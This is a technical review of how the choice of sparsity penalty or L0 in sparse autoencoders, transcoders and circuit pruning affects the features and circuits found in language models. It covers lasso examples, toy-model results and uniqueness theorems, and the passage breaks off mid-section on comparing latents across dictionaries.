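# How Sensitive Interpretability Conclusions Are to the Choice of Sparsity Penalty

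## What a sparsity penalty does to features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network, usually a language model, computes and how, in terms of parts a person can understand. The two main kinds of parts are features, which are concepts or variables the model represents internally, and circuits, which are small groups of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. A large model has too many components for anyone to examine them all, so most methods look for an explanation that uses only a few, and every such method needs a setting for how few. This sparsity setting may be a penalty coefficient, a fixed number of active units or a cut-off for discarding weak connections. Researchers choose its value, sometimes by eye, and a different value can produce a different list of features or a different circuit.

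### Why sparse dictionaries

At each layer of a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers take as input. On the standard account, many of these numbers, or neurons, respond to several unrelated things, so neurons can't be matched one-to-one with concepts. Under the usual alternative, the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and a token's vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose vector might add up directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

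Concepts greatly outnumber dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so the concept directions have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. A reading along one direction therefore picks up a little of the others. Superposition can work because few concepts are present at once. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two features share a single dimension. As both features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers them almost perfectly, while any linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each.

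An interpreter who has only the vectors must infer the directions from them. Standard tools such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is too few. A larger set of directions, known as a dictionary, can have more directions than the space has dimensions, but then the same vector generally has infinitely many exact decompositions. The usual rule for choosing among them is to prefer those that use few directions. This preference for sparsity therefore helps define the answer, and its strength matters. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that, under their assumptions, even an undersized dictionary approximately recovers the most common of the true features. But they assume that the dictionary has the same limit on active directions per input as the true description, and they stress that a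 suitable limit is important in practice too, with some leeway.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for learning such a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rebuilds a model's activation vectors from a few learned directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

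$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's decoder direction. The function $\sigma$ sets many entries to exactly zero. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two main terms,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

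where the squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, $S$ measures how far the code is from sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ fixes the rate of exchange between them. The two goals conflict. With a dictionary of fixed size, a sparser code generally means a worse reconstruction.

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a latent and for the thing the model represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a useful distinction between the two. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and whether it captures a feature of the model has to be checked for each latent. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. A lower L0 means a sparser explanation.

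SAE designs differ in how they arrive at an L0. The original design uses the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activations, as $S$. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The L1 norm is smooth enough to use instead, but it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so the trained SAE systematically underestimates how strongly its latents should fire. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and found that it gets worse as $\lambda$ rises. Scaling the activations down and the decoder directions up also lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training has to hold the decoder directions to unit length.

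JumpReLU SAEs go back to penalizing the number of active latents, adding $\lambda$ to the loss for each one. Each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta$; below it the activation is zero, and above it the value passes through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these thresholds by estimating the gradient of the average loss, which changes smoothly even though the loss on any single input does not. Their formula implies that training raises a latent's threshold until its weakest remaining activations each reduce squared error by about $\lambda$.

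With L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, the researcher sets $\lambda$ and finds out afterwards what L0 it produced. With TopK SAEs, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the researcher sets L0 directly. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is $k$ by construction and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs. The average L0 is still $k$, but one input may use a single latent and another more than 80. After training, a single global threshold replaces the batch comparison, so the SAE can process inputs one at a time.

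Fixing $k$ is mathematically equivalent to choosing a penalty. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains that a TopK constraint corresponds to a separate penalty coefficient for each input, set so that exactly $k$ latents survive, while BatchTopK corresponds to one shared coefficient per batch. In practice, $k$ is easier to interpret than a coefficient. To match TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues needed JumpReLU coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on the small language model GPT-2 Small, and of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on the larger Gemma 2 2B. Going from 64 active latents to 16 therefore took a fivefold increase in $\lambda$ on GPT-2 Small and a twentyfold increase on Gemma 2 2B. Because a value of $\lambda$ means little outside the experiment it came from, L0 is the better basis for comparison.

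### From latents to circuits

An SAE describes what a layer holds at one point, which is not yet an account of how the model got there. Between one layer's latents and the next stands a feed-forward block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, whose many neurons make the connections hard to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a relative of the SAE to stand in for that block. Their transcoder takes the block's input and predicts its output through sparse latents, with the loss

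$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1,$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of latent activations. Only the target of the reconstruction has changed. The gain is a simple rule for influence. Leaving aside paths through the attention heads, an earlier latent contributes to a later one its own activation on the current prompt, multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The activation depends on the prompt; the dot product comes from the weights alone.

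Applying a rule of this kind to every pair of active latents gives an attribution graph, whose weighted edges estimate how much one latent contributes to another on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) built such graphs with cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graphs also have nodes for the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the transcoder's reconstruction errors. In one example, the prompt introduces "The National Digital Analytics Group" and ends with "(N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through latents that favour that word's first letter to the output.

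A circuit is a subgraph of a model's components or latents that is supposed to account for a behaviour. Many circuits come from a different procedure that works directly on the model's own components, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the signal along one connection with the value it would have had on a corrupted version of the prompt, and records how far the output moves. Averaging over many prompts gives each connection a score. A selection rule, with settings that include a sparsity threshold, then turns the scores into a circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that this last step can turn small fluctuations in the scores into large differences in the circuit, since a slight change in score can move a connection across the threshold.

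Researchers usually check a circuit by measuring its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces when they ablate everything outside it (remove its effect) or patch in values from another prompt. Suppose a model prefers the correct verb form by a margin of 4, and this margin falls to 0 when every component is ablated. A circuit that gives a margin of 3 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.75. Usage varies somewhat. Méloux and colleagues, for example, count the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

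### Three places where a sparsity setting enters

A finished circuit diagram may depend on sparsity settings at three stages, and papers do not always make clear which setting was varied.

Researchers first set the level of sparsity when they train the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds, based on what gave readable results in their graph viewer. Changing this target means retraining the dictionary, which can move every decoder direction. The explanation can then differ in which features it uses as well as how many.

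Researchers then prune the graph, since even with sparse latents a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues kept the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for roughly 98% of what remained. This typically cut the nodes tenfold and the edges about five hundredfold. They call the thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough for a person to read. Pruning selects from a fixed set of latents. If the ranking of the nodes stays the same, a stricter cut-off can only remove nodes, so the nodes it keeps are always a subset of those kept by a looser one. Retraining a dictionary doesn't guarantee that the old and new node sets will nest in this way.

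The last choice is how faithful a circuit must be before anyone interprets it. A low requirement allows a simpler explanation. Shi and colleagues give the example of Samuel Marks and colleagues, who built circuits from SAE latents for subject-verb agreement in the small language model Pythia-70M. About 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the circuits the researchers interpreted were even smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21, so any conclusions about grammar drawn from them cover only about a fifth of the behaviour.

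Sparsity is one of several choices researchers make in a circuit analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight: the size threshold, the discovery objective, the ablation method, the way of corrupting prompts, the evaluation metric, the prompt wording, the random seed and the level of detail. If researchers change several of these at once, they cannot attribute the result to the threshold.

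### The smallest example

The effect of a penalty is easiest to see in the lasso, a regression method that the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. Given an outcome $y$ and a matrix $X$ of predictors, the lasso picks the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

The lasso is closely related to the L1 SAE. With the decoder held fixed, finding the best code for one activation vector is a lasso problem in which the vector is $y$ and the decoder directions are the predictors. It differs from the standard lasso in the factor of one half and in requiring feature activations to be nonnegative.

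When the predictors are orthonormal (mutually perpendicular and of unit length), the problem splits into one small problem per variable. If $b_j$ is the ordinary least-squares coefficient, the lasso minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_j - b_j)^2 + \lambda|\beta_j|$. For a positive $\beta_j$ the derivative is $\beta_j - b_j + \lambda$, which is zero at $\beta_j = b_j - \lambda$. That solution makes sense only if $b_j$ exceeds $\lambda$; otherwise the minimum lies at zero. Negative coefficients behave as a mirror image, and the general solution is the soft-threshold rule

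$$\hat\beta_j = \text{sign}(b_j)\,\max(|b_j| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

Take four variables with least-squares coefficients 3, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2.

| Penalty | Variable A | Variable B | Variable C | Variable D | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| λ = 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An analyst who sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 reports that A, B and C matter, while one who sets it to 1.1 on the same data reports only A and B. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and the data contain no sharp break between B and C, whose coefficients differ by only 0.2. The question of which variables matter therefore has no answer until someone fixes $\lambda$. Some conclusions hold over a wider range of penalties than others. Variable A stays in the model for every penalty below 3, but B stays without C only for penalties from 1.0 up to 1.2. The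 regularization path, which is the sequence of solutions as $\lambda$ runs from large to zero, shows these differences. The table also shows shrinkage, since B's coefficient at 1.1 is a twelfth of its original value.

The lasso behaves most simply when the predictors are orthonormal. As the penalty grows, variables leave the model for good, smallest coefficient first. When predictors are correlated, variables can leave in a different order or return, and the lasso's choice among near-substitutes can be unstable. Dictionary learning is more complicated still, because the predictors (the decoder directions) are learned in the same training run as the coefficients.

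### Deciding whether two results are the same

To test whether a latent survives a change of setting, a researcher needs a rule for recognizing it in another SAE. Latents have no natural order, so latent 512 in one dictionary need not correspond to latent 512 in another. The common rule counts two latents as a match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use this threshold, following earlier work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, and match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They pair latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and count a match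 only if both pairings give the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The pairing method seems to matter little, since the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98% when Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one pairing.

A match at a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. But a cosine of 0.7 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, and a latent that only just passes shares about half of its squared length with its partner. A match is therefore good evidence that two latents are related, but weaker evidence that they mean the same thing.

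The usual measure of similarity between circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical circuits. It needs careful interpretation when the sparsity setting changes, because a difference in circuit size lowers it even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one. For example, a 50-edge circuit contained in a 200-edge circuit scores 0.25. Two 100-edge circuits that share only 40 edges also score 0.25, although most of their edges differ.

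### Three views

The features and circuits that researchers report at one sparsity setting may not appear at another, and there are different views on what that would mean. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs have a correct sparsity, and that an L0 too far above or below it produces latents that blend several features. Another view is that sparsity sets the level of description, so different settings divide the same activations more coarsely or finely and none is the true one. Paulo and Belrose come close to this view when they call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition", based on evidence from random seeds. A more cautious view, similar to Méloux and colleagues' call for routine reporting of stability, is that researchers should report only the structure they find across many settings.

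## The view that there is one correct sparsity level

In *Sparse but Wrong*, first posted in August 2025 and published at ICML in 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that activations contain a definite average number of features per input, the true L0. In their view, an SAE with a different L0 learns directions that don't match the model's features. If they are right, and two researchers find different features at L0s of 30 and 200, at least one of them has the wrong features. They therefore reject the idea that researchers can choose L0 by preference, accepting a larger reconstruction error in exchange for shorter explanations. Papers that introduce an SAE design suggest this idea when they train the SAE at several values of L0 and plot the error at each one, as they usually do.

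### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore made artificial activations. They picked a set of mutually perpendicular feature directions, switched each feature on at random with a chosen probability and a varying strength, and added up the active ones. The SAE receives only these sums, and the researchers can compare its latents with the features they chose. They mostly used BatchTopK SAEs, in which L0 doesn't have to be a whole number.

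Their smallest model has five features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, so failure to find it can't explain the result. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0, but no component of one another's features. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features. The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7, and below that the latents barely resembled the features.

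The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

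The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an earlier version with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, in which setting L0 too low caused different errors from setting it too high. At an L0 of 4, all the other latents absorbed part of the one feature they were all correlated with. At 6, some latents were slightly off, with no such pattern, and at 8 most were wrong.

Negative mixing may be the more troublesome kind in practice, because most pairs of concepts rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". A researcher who adds that latent's direction to a model's activations to steer the model towards French poetry also subtracts Harry Potter, and the result may not correspond to any concept.

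### A two-feature example

The failure at low L0 follows from the squared error itself, as an example with two features shows. Suppose the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular and of unit length. They occur together on 20% of inputs, $f_1$ occurs alone on 20%, $f_2$ occurs alone on 20%, and neither occurs on 40%. The SAE has two latents, but only one may fire on any input. If the latents point exactly along the features, the SAE reconstructs inputs with a single feature perfectly. On inputs with both features, it misses one of them, which gives a squared error of 1, so the average loss is 0.2.

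Now tilt each latent by an angle $\theta$ towards the other feature:

$$l_1 = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2, \qquad l_2 = \sin\theta\, f_1 + \cos\theta\, f_2.$$

The best reconstruction from one latent is the projection of the input onto it. For $f_1$ alone this leaves a squared error of $1-\cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$, and the same holds for $f_2$. The sum $f_1+f_2$ has a squared length of 2, and its projection has a squared length of $(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2 = 1+\sin 2\theta$, so the error is $1-\sin 2\theta$. The average loss is

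$$L(\theta) = 0.2\,(1-\sin 2\theta) + 0.4\,\sin^2\theta.$$

| Tilt | Error with both features | Error with one feature | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 10° | 0.658 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| 22.5° | 0.293 | 0.146 | 0.117 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.200 |

For a small tilt $\theta$, the loss falls in proportion to $\theta$ on inputs with both features and rises in proportion to $\theta^2$ on the others. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total loss, so gradient descent moves away from the correct solution. The best equal tilt is 22.5 degrees, but unequal tilts do better. If $l_2$ stays on $f_2$ and only $l_1$ tilts, by about 31.7 degrees, the loss falls to about 0.076, the lowest possible with one active latent. The two latents then have a cosine of 0.53, although the features are orthogonal. The tilted latent still has a cosine of 0.85 with its own feature, so it would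 pass the usual matching threshold of 0.7 even though it mixes the two features.

The same two features show what goes wrong when L0 is too high. Let both latents fire on every input, and tilt them away from each other, so that $l_1 = \cos\theta\, f_1 - \sin\theta\, f_2$ and $l_2 = -\sin\theta\, f_1 + \cos\theta\, f_2$. Then

$$f_1 = \frac{\cos\theta\, l_1 + \sin\theta\, l_2}{\cos 2\theta},$$

and both activations are positive for any tilt between 0 and 45 degrees. The SAE can reconstruct $f_2$ and $f_1+f_2$ exactly as well. All these dictionaries have zero error, so the loss gives training no reason to choose the true one. A low L0 makes the correct dictionary costly, whereas a high L0 makes it one of many equally good solutions.

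### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove two theorems about low L0. The first is for two features and one permitted latent, as in the example above, and concludes that the dictionary with the lowest expected error mixes the features. The second is for any number of perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with one latent per feature, no biases, and the same directions in its encoder and decoder. If some inputs have more than $k$ active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. Suppose latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is active but its own latent misses the cut, and let $P$ be the probability of this event. Tilting latent $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$ changes the expected loss at the rate

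$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j],$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features and the average is over inputs where the event happens. Both strengths are positive, so the loss always falls.

However, the theorem doesn't quite describe the experiments, because its condition concerns the largest number of features on any input, not the average. In the two-feature example, inputs contain 0.8 features on average, less than the one latent allowed, yet mixing features still lowers the loss. A BatchTopK SAE can work with an L0 equal to the average because it can use fewer latents on simple inputs and more on inputs with many features. A TopK SAE needs a $k$ large enough for the input with the most features, which allows degenerate solutions on inputs with fewer. There may be no $k$ that suits a TopK SAE on every input,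 even if the features have a definite true L0.

The formula also doesn't match the sign of the mixing. It implies that a latent should tilt towards any feature that sometimes occurs alongside its own, whatever their correlation, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the tilt reverses for anticorrelated features, but this doesn't follow from their formula. The most likely reason is that the trained SAEs have biases, which can absorb the average contribution of the missing features, so that only departures from the average matter. The theorem does show that a low $k$ pushes training away from the correct dictionary, but the evidence that the mixing follows the correlations comes from the experiments.

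### Starting too high and starting too low

The two errors also differ in whether later training can undo them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model with an L0 that started at 20 or at 2, moved steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. The researchers attribute this to mixtures learned at low L0 sitting in a local minimum, with no comparable obstacle when L0 is too high. More training might have repaired some of the damage, since 5,000 steps is not very long. Still, anyone who adjusts L0 during training has good reason to start above the target and lower it.

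Experiments with JumpReLU SAEs gave some further support for the view that there is one correct L0. When the researchers varied the penalty coefficient widely, L0 tended to stay near 11. An SAE that learns a threshold for each latent seems to reach the true L0 without precise tuning, at least on this simple data.

### Why reconstruction error is a poor guide

These results undermine the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot sparsity against reconstruction. On the 50-feature model, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE from the true features, and at the same L0 its error was 4.88. The true dictionary had the larger error at L0s below 11, even where the trained latents looked almost nothing like the features. In the smaller experiment in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, the error was 0.42 for the broken SAE and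 0.53 for the correct one. A training method that always returned the true features would therefore look worse than existing methods on such a plot.

Reconstruction error still has some use, since a dictionary that reconstructs badly at a high L0 is certainly missing something. But when L0 is below the true value, a lower error may come from more mixing, and the plot doesn't show whether it does.

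There are other reasons to distrust reconstruction scores. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several SAE designs on much larger artificial data. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose each latent to explain what the previous ones left over, reconstructed the data best but matched the true features poorly. When the features overlapped more, this design's reconstructions improved but its latents got worse. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on real activations can have a good overall score because it accurately reconstructs one very large, dominant direction, and still make large errors on everything else.

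### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Beyond toy-model results for particular SAEs, there is a mathematical argument that sparsity can pick out one dictionary. Its classical form uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Suppose a vector had two different codes, each with at most $k$ active latents. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no such combination exists, so the code is unique. The condition gets harder to meet as $k$ grows, which fits the finding that a high L0 permits degenerate solutions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is intractable for large dictionaries. Researchers rely instead on simpler conditions, such as a limit on how much any two directions overlap.

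That argument applies to a given dictionary. Peng and colleagues ask when the dictionary itself is unique. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ features, which they call atoms, each with a non-negative strength. They also assume that combinations of up to $2K$ atom directions never come close to cancelling. Formally, if the columns of $A$ are the atoms' directions, there is a fixed $\gamma > 0$ such that $\|Av\|_2 \ge \gamma\|v\|_2$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Finally, they assume that the data is rich, meaning that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together, with strengths varied enough that the inputs don't all fall into a few smaller subspaces.

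Under these assumptions, any dictionary that describes the activations exactly with $M$ directions and at most $K$ active at once is the true dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. Every exact dictionary, whatever its size, uses at least $K$ directions on some input, and one with fewer than $M$ directions uses at least $2K$.

The main idea of the proof is geometric. Inputs that share the same $K$ atoms fill a $K$-dimensional space, and another dictionary with the same limit must also have $K$ directions that span that space. Two such spaces with only one atom in common intersect in a single line. Both dictionaries must contain that line, which is the atom's direction.

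The theorem defines the correct sparsity level as $K$, the smallest number of active directions that allows an exact description, which doesn't depend on anyone's preference for short explanations. However, it doesn't cover a dictionary of the same size with a limit above $K$, where the toy SAEs found degenerate solutions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) has a related uniqueness result for an unknown number of features, but it also assumes a maximum number of features per input.

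Richness is a demanding condition. Peng and colleagues discuss an example in which every cat input is the sum of "pet" and "cat", and every dog input is the sum of "pet" and "dog", always at equal strength. The sparsest description of this data is wrong, because two blended directions, "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", describe every input exactly with one active latent, while the three true features need two. Peng and colleagues also prove a result for hierarchies of this kind when the strengths of parent and child features vary more freely. In that case, a large enough dictionary contains latents that fire on the same inputs as the common parents and their children, although their directions may differ from the true ones.

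### The recovery principle

Real SAEs are probably far smaller than the true dictionary and never reconstruct perfectly, so exact uniqueness says little about them directly. Peng and colleagues' second main result, the recovery principle, is meant for this case. It assumes that each input has exactly $K$ active atoms, that no atom always accompanies another, and that strengths are spread out rather than concentrated on a few values. Now take a dictionary of $m$ directions, fewer than $M$, that uses at most $K$ at once and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It contains a close match for every atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

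$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. The intuition is that a good dictionary of this size has an error no larger than roughly what those omitted atoms contribute. Misrepresenting a sufficiently common atom would cost more than that.

The theorem guarantees recovery of only a few atoms. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ falls roughly as $1/m$, and the theorem covers about the $\sqrt{m/C}$ most common atoms. Even with $C=1$, a dictionary of 10,000 latents would be guaranteed to contain only about 100 of them, and the real constant is larger. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share, so the bound is probably far from tight. Peng and colleagues also checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

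The choice of $k$ matters because the proof matches each $K$-dimensional space in the data with $K$ directions in the dictionary. A dictionary that can use only $k < K$ directions can't span such a space, so it has to leave something out on most inputs. Blending atoms that often occur together then lowers the error, as in the two-feature example. Peng and colleagues call such blends molecules. Their simulations used eight active atoms per input and values of $k$ from 1 to 32, and suggested that the exact value of $k$ is not critical.

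The two groups largely agree on practice. Peng and colleagues expect that Anthropic's large SAEs allow too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the same of most public SAEs, many of which have an L0 below 100. They base this on a measure of how much decoder directions overlap, which suggests an L0 of roughly 200 for the layers they studied.

### Where the case is weakest

Both arguments assume linear features and a true L0. The toy models show that the wrong L0 gives the wrong features if activations are built this way, but they can't show that a language model's activations are. In the toy data a feature is either on or off, so counting the active ones is easy. If real features fade gradually from strong to negligible, the count depends on the threshold chosen, and the true L0 is no better defined than the right number of variables in the lasso example. The theory also needs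 only a small number of features to be active on any one input, which so far is mostly a hope. In the comments on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reply to a question about endless rare features says that this is "hopefully" the case.

Some features may not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge earlier work on concepts that models arrange in a circle, and restrict their claims to linear features. They argue that SAEs already fail in the easy linear case, so there is no reason to expect them to do better in a harder one. That is a fair argument about SAEs, but it doesn't help establish that a correct L0 exists, because it is unclear how many active features a point on a circle should count as.

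The toy experiments also depend on knowing the features in advance. When the true directions are perpendicular by construction, any mixing must be the SAE's error, but in a trained network it might come from the network itself. Shi and colleagues describe cases in which a network gives correlated features partly aligned directions, so that each helps to reconstruct the other, and they warn that a method that looks for separate directions may count this as a failure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern of mixing when they repeated their experiments with slightly overlapping features, but they didn't make the overlaps follow the correlations, as a network might.

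Even if the theory is right, a layer of a model has no single correct L0, because the correct value depends on the size of the dictionary and may differ between latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 was near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features, rather than 11. Some mixing remained at that L0 because the dictionary was too small. In Gemma 2 2B, they found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

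The correct L0 also doesn't guarantee the correct features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that when an SAE with an L1 penalty reaches its best solution, no latent fires only while another is firing. A true "cat" feature that always comes with "pet" would do that. Activating "pet" and "cat" separately at strength 1 adds 2 units of L1 penalty, while a single latent along their sum adds only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The single latent has the smaller penalty at every positive $\lambda$, so no choice of $\lambda$ can bring back the two original features. A hard limit on the number of active latents doesn't penalize total activation, which is partly why Peng and colleagues can prove a more favourable result about hierarchies.

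Proofs about trainable SAEs, as opposed to ideal dictionaries, are more limited. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that almost every input with any feature has just one, which is very different from an L0 of 200. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet the conditions for a unique code, and that even if they do, an SAE's simple encoder may be unable to find that code.

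Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own *SynthSAEBench* is the most direct test of whether the right L0 is enough. Its artificial data have 16,384 linear features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and a true L0 of 34. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0s from 15 to 45 and measured how well each latent detected its closest feature. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). The best SAE design peaked at about 0.88, while classifiers trained on labelled examples reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. No L0 in the range gave a fully correct dictionary. Having far fewer latents than features is enough to make latents mix features, so the result doesn't refute the claim that a wrong L0 does harm. But recall rose with L0 while precision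 fell, so the best L0 on these data depended partly on whether a researcher would rather avoid missed features or false detections.

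## The view that sparsity sets the level of description

One dictionary might describe a mention of Albert Einstein with a single "Einstein" latent, and another with separate latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Both descriptions can be accurate, and which is more useful depends on the question. Some researchers think this is normal for SAEs. In their view, different settings divide the same activations in different ways, and none of these divisions is the true one, so a researcher should choose the setting that suits their purpose.

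*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) presents the most detailed case. The paper calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique, complete (no features are missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). It then compares SAEs of different sizes to see whether any of them meet this standard.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

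Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its latents, a researcher can add a latent from one SAE to another trained on the same layer and measure how the reconstruction error changes. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. They did it with eight SAEs of between 768 and 98,304 latents trained on GPT-2 Small, and with two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

A latent from a larger SAE is called novel if adding it to a smaller SAE lowers the smaller one's error, because it must carry information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the combined SAE is counting something twice, and the latent is called a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so latents were classified by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE. A latent counted as novel if this similarity was below 0.7 on GPT-2 or below 0.4 on Gemma.

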